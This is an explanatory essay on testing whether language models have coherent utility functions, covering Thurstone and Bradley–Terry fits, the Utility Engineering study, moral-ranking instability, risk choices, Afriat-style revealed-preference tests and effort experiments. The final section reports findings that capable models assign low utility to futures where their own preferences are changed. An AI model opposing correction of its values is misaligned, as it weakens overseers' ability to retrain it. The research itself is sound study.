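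A random utility model explains why the answers vary. It gives each option a score, adds random noise to each score every time the question is asked, and picks the option with the higher total. If the noise is independent and follows the same distribution for every option, p(X, Y) depends only on the gap between the two scores. When X scores at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, the gap between X and Z is at least as large as either of the other two gaps, so strong stochastic transitivity holds.

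In a version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the noise follows a bell curve, and its spread can differ between options. If μ is an option's average score and σ² is its variance, then:

p(X, Y) = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In any pair, the option with the higher average wins more than half the time, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. The strong version can fail if the variances differ.

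### Why forced choice hides preferential gaps

A model that picks the Fabergé egg over the wedding album half the time may be indifferent or have a preferential gap. As with the woman who faced this choice, adding a dollar to the egg helps to tell the two apart:

| Choice | Indifferent model | Model with a preferential gap |
|---|---|---|
| Egg and $1 over egg | nearly always | nearly always |
| Egg over album | half the time | half the time |
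| Egg and $1 over album | nearly always | about half the time |

The right-hand column satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the strong version. Thornley's group made a similar comparison when they varied the value of the coins in their shutdown tests.

Even this comparison doesn't settle whether the preferences are complete, because Thurstone's model can fit the right-hand column. If the egg has an average score of 0, the egg with a dollar 0.5 and the album 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3, the three probabilities are about 99.98%, 50% and 57%. On this reading, the language model has an ordinary utility function, with very noisy scores for the album. So a good fit to a random utility model doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete.

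### A utility function for 500 outcomes

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers described 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and gave 23 language models released by the end of 2024 forced choices between pairs of them. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only around 9,000, concentrating on outcomes with close scores and few comparisons so far. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. They then fitted Thurstone's model to the answers and checked how well it predicted the language model's majority choice in pairs they had left out.

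The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of these choices for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues compared this with 50.3% for a program that answers at random. They also looked for cycles among randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of these sets formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss settled each pair.

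Mazeika and colleagues claim that coherence rises with scale, and that value systems have therefore emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Across their models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Differences in comprehension could also explain this trend. A small model that misunderstands the question will answer almost at random, so its choices will look incoherent whether or not it has anything like preferences.

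Their evidence on completeness is weaker. They measured how decisive each model was and interpreted greater decisiveness as a form of emerging completeness. An agent that is indifferent between every pair of outcomes has complete preferences, but it would get the lowest possible score on this measure. They also found that when GPT-4o didn't clearly favour either outcome, it often favoured the letter A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. A model that always answers "A" will look indifferent, because it will choose each outcome exactly half the time once the researcher averages over both orders of the options.

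The test of expected utility is more informative. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in more capable models. This result could easily have been different, because the scale of the fitted utilities comes from how often a model chooses each outcome, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived theirs from choices between lotteries. But a mismatch wouldn't prove that a model violates their axioms, since different utilities that rank the outcomes in the same order might fit its choices between lotteries perfectly.

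### One ordering or several

Most of the models' choices fit one ordering, but the exceptions may also follow a pattern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. In each task, the models compared pairs from a set of 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger American city, or the isotope with the longer half-life.

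For each set of three items, Chawla and colleagues measured how far p(X, Z) fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. They then simulated how large the shortfall would be if the model had a single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise. The measured shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. This was still true when they looked only at questions with the same wording and order of presentation. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sooner sacrifice a male athlete than a male executive, and the executive than an old woman, but would much sooner sacrifice the old woman than the athlete.

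Chawla and colleagues say their test rules out Thurstone's model, among others. This is correct if every option has the same variance, but Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between outcomes, so their model can violate the strong version of transitivity. It can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, so cycles are stronger evidence against a single utility function than those violations are.

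Alternatively, the model may have several orderings and use different ones on different occasions. Suppose it uses each of the orderings XYZ, YZX and ZXY a third of the time. It then chooses X over Y two thirds of the time, and does the same for Y over Z and Z over X. Each ordering is transitive, but the model's more frequent choices form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect among voters in the eighteenth century.

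Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of this kind, in which ordering k has a weight πₖ and gives item i a score θᵢₖ:

p(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))]

The fraction after (1 − αₖ) is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard random utility model, and αₖ is the chance that the language model picks at random regardless of the scores. To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, each fifth of the pairs was held out in turn and predicted from the rest. The mixture did as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the runaway car and the half-lives.

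Some of the orderings reflect confusion about facts rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in population in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main ordering. The mixture also can't explain every violation. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit gave practically all the weight to one ordering, although Chawla and colleagues report significant violations across all the models and tasks. Two other fits used nearly five orderings, the maximum allowed, and in simulations the method became less reliable at five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently confirmed that the orderings correspond to anything inside the models, and that noise correlated between comparisons could look the same.

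If the mixtures are real, they are relevant to the argument from coherence, because they resemble the set of utility functions that represents a preferential gap. The woman with the egg and the album had two such functions. If she picked one at random for each decision, she would choose the egg with a dollar over the album about half the time, as in the right-hand column of the table. She could also lose money in the two-offer pump, since one function might favour the first swap and the other the second. These tests present each question separately, so they can't show whether a model would avoid such losses by following a rule like Thornley's.

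### Moral rankings that depend on the question

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for mixtures and mostly didn't find them. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, which of two acts was morally worse. The acts violated seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and not causing physical harm. The researchers used six sets of acts of differing severity and presented each in two orders, for 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all. They read the probabilities from the model's first token instead of sampling answers.

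| Condition | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| A single ordering | in every pair, at least half the choices follow the ordering | 36 of 60 |
| A decisive ordering | in every pair, at least nine tenths of the choices follow it | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of orderings | picking an ordering at random could produce all the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

Fewer sets of choice probabilities fit a mixture of orderings than fit a single ordering, because a mixture limits how large the probabilities can be together. In any ordering of X, Y and Z, at least one and at most two of the claims "X beats Y", "Y beats Z" and "Z beats X" are true. So for any mixture, p(X, Y) + p(Y, Z) + p(Z, X) must lie between 1 and 2. Suppose a model chooses X over Y and Y over Z 95% of the time each, but X over Z only 60% of the time. Its choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but the sum is 0.95 + 0.95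 + 0.4 = 2.3, so no mixture fits them.

Even the sets that fit a single ordering were unstable. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order in which the acts appeared changed the ranking or which comparisons contradicted it. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst violation to the second least bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture, and their rankings were nearly identical. The orderings produced by averaging matched none of the individual sets, even though they made the models look as if they shared stable moral priorities. Gemini's average fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did. One reason is that averaging conflicting answers pulls probabilities towards 1/2, and three probabilities near 1/2 add up to about 1.5, well within the limits for a mixture.

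Wasson and colleagues disagree with Chawla and colleagues partly because the two groups asked different questions. Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture of orderings predicts a model's choices better than a single ordering does, which it can do while still describing them poorly. Wasson and colleagues asked whether a mixture could have produced the choices at all. Chawla and colleagues also didn't include the order of presentation as a variable in their mixture, so some of their orderings may reflect the kind of order effect Wasson and colleagues found.

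Wasson and colleagues tested models that answered without reasoning first, and they note that models allowed to elaborate sometimes reach different conclusions. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found that models satisfied them more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The instability may therefore be smaller in common use, where models now often reason first. But some of Tak and colleagues' questions stated a clear goal, so part of the improvement may come from better instruction-following rather than more consistent preferences.

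### Choices under risk

A ranking of outcomes gives little information about how a model treats risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, and to answer with a single token. Every model was averse to risk, but to different degrees, so a household's portfolio would depend on which company's model it asked for advice. The models almost never chose an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive.

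But the strength of these preferences changed with things that shouldn't matter. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change how much a model favoured it, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others. Economists call the second effect a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which Buchanan and Foster didn't test. They also didn't test for preferential gaps, because they counted a model's preferences as complete if it answered with one of the labels on the menu.

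Tak and colleagues got a different result with a small model, Qwen3-4B, when it reasoned before answering. The model took a gamble almost exactly when the average winnings exceeded the sure amount, with no sign of risk aversion. But it preferred known odds to unknown ones, as people do with Ellsberg's urn, although a single such choice could also come from a belief that the unknown odds are bad. When the prompt told the model to feel mildly afraid, it never gambled. A utility function fitted to its neutral answers would not have predicted this, so the fit applies to the model together with its prompt.

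### Tests that need no correct answers

Economists faced a similar problem because they had records of what people bought but no access to their preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved exactly when a finite list of purchases is consistent with maximising a utility function. Unlike the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, his theorem doesn't require a preference between every possible pair of options.

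Suppose a shopper makes these purchases:

| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Basket | Spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | £10 | £8 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | £10 | £8 |

Each week she could have afforded the other week's basket with £2 to spare, so she seems to prefer the first basket in the first week and the second basket in the second. If she had bought each basket in the other week, she would have had the same six coffees and six teas for £16 instead of £20.

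The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference extends this to longer chains. Basket X is revealed preferred to basket Y if she bought X when Y cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases leads from X to Y. The axiom requires that if X is revealed preferred to Y, then X cost at least as much as Y when she bought Y.

Afriat showed that purchases satisfy this axiom if and only if we can give each purchase t a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t:

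uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent at t)

We can read uₜ as the utility of basket t and λₜ as the value of an extra pound at the time of that purchase. For the coffee and tea, the inequalities require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Each basket would need a lower utility than the other, so no numbers satisfy both inequalities.

When the numbers exist, they define a utility function over all baskets, including ones she never bought. The utility U(x) of basket x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x at the prices of t − amount spent at t) across all purchases t. The inequalities guarantee that U gives the basket she bought at t the utility uₜ. Any other basket she could have afforded at t cost no more than she spent, so its utility is at most uₜ. Every time, therefore, she bought the best basket she could afford.

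Andrews, whose measure of sure loss applies the same idea to probabilities, proposes testing language models this way. An examiner gives a model a role, a budget and a list of prices, changes the prices many times, and checks the purchases for contradictions. She doesn't need to know which basket is correct or ask people to rate the answers. She can score the model with an index that Afriat introduced in 1973. She counts a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the model spent, and finds the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the coffee and tea example, this value is 0.8. Andrews suggests that developers could also train models to raise this score.

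Andrews cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on this index, higher than people scored in comparable studies. But the experiment used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the model had few chances to make inconsistent choices. Another study he cites found that models followed the axiom much less closely when prompted to act as a particular kind of expert.

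A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito extends the approach to beliefs. Suppose an agent can buy tickets that pay £1 if it rains and tickets that pay £1 if it is dry. On one day a rain ticket costs twice as much as a dry ticket, and the agent buys more rain tickets. If it is risk-averse or risk-neutral, it must think rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. On another day the two tickets cost the same and it buys more dry tickets, so it must think dry weather is at least as likely as rain. No single set of probabilities fits both purchases. Echenique and Saito's axiom rules out all contradictions of this kind, so a model that satisfies it chooses as if it maximised expected utility with some fixed probabilities.

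Andrews emphasises that passing such tests doesn't show whether a model's goals are good. The tests also can't establish that its preferences are complete. A shopper with preferential gaps may happen to make purchases that fit a utility function, and Afriat's theorem would then yield a complete ranking that she doesn't have.

### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

If a fitted utility function describes something a model is trying to achieve, the model should act to bring about outcomes with high utility. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence of this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, although these answers are still stated preferences rather than actions.

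Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains. Three domains concerned saving lives (of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species), and the fourth concerned political policies. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

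The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

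Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons to check that the quality of the entries could change at all:

| Change to the prompt | How often the entry with the change won |
|---|---|
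| Urging the model to make an effort | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Making the prize a harmful cause instead of naming none | 40.5% |

The effort instruction worked in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, in which case even an agent with strong preferences would have had no reason to try harder. The result for harmful causes counts against this explanation, since it shows that a described consequence can affect a model's work. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the models may have reacted to the mention of a harmful cause without expecting any real consequence.

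### What a good fit supports

The high accuracies are good evidence that a fitted utility function will predict further choices between similar outcomes when someone asks in the same way. Other uses of the function need separate evidence. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This is a striking bias in its answers, and it would matter if someone used the model to make such choices. But when Zhou and Ackerman offered models prizes that included lives saved in different countries, the models didn't write better essays for the nationalities they ranked higher. The exchange rate summarises GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes, and only a different experiment could show that the model will act to save one group at the expense of another.

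The fit also doesn't determine what a model values. Omohundro expected consistent agents to gather resources and protect their goals, and Mazeika and colleagues looked for both in the fitted utilities. They scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. More capable models, whose choices were also more coherent, tended to give lower utility to power that depends on force or coercion, and showed no trend for other kinds of power. But they were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strongest ones. Mazeika and colleagues call this pattern concerning, but add that it doesn't show that present models actively resist attempts to change their values.
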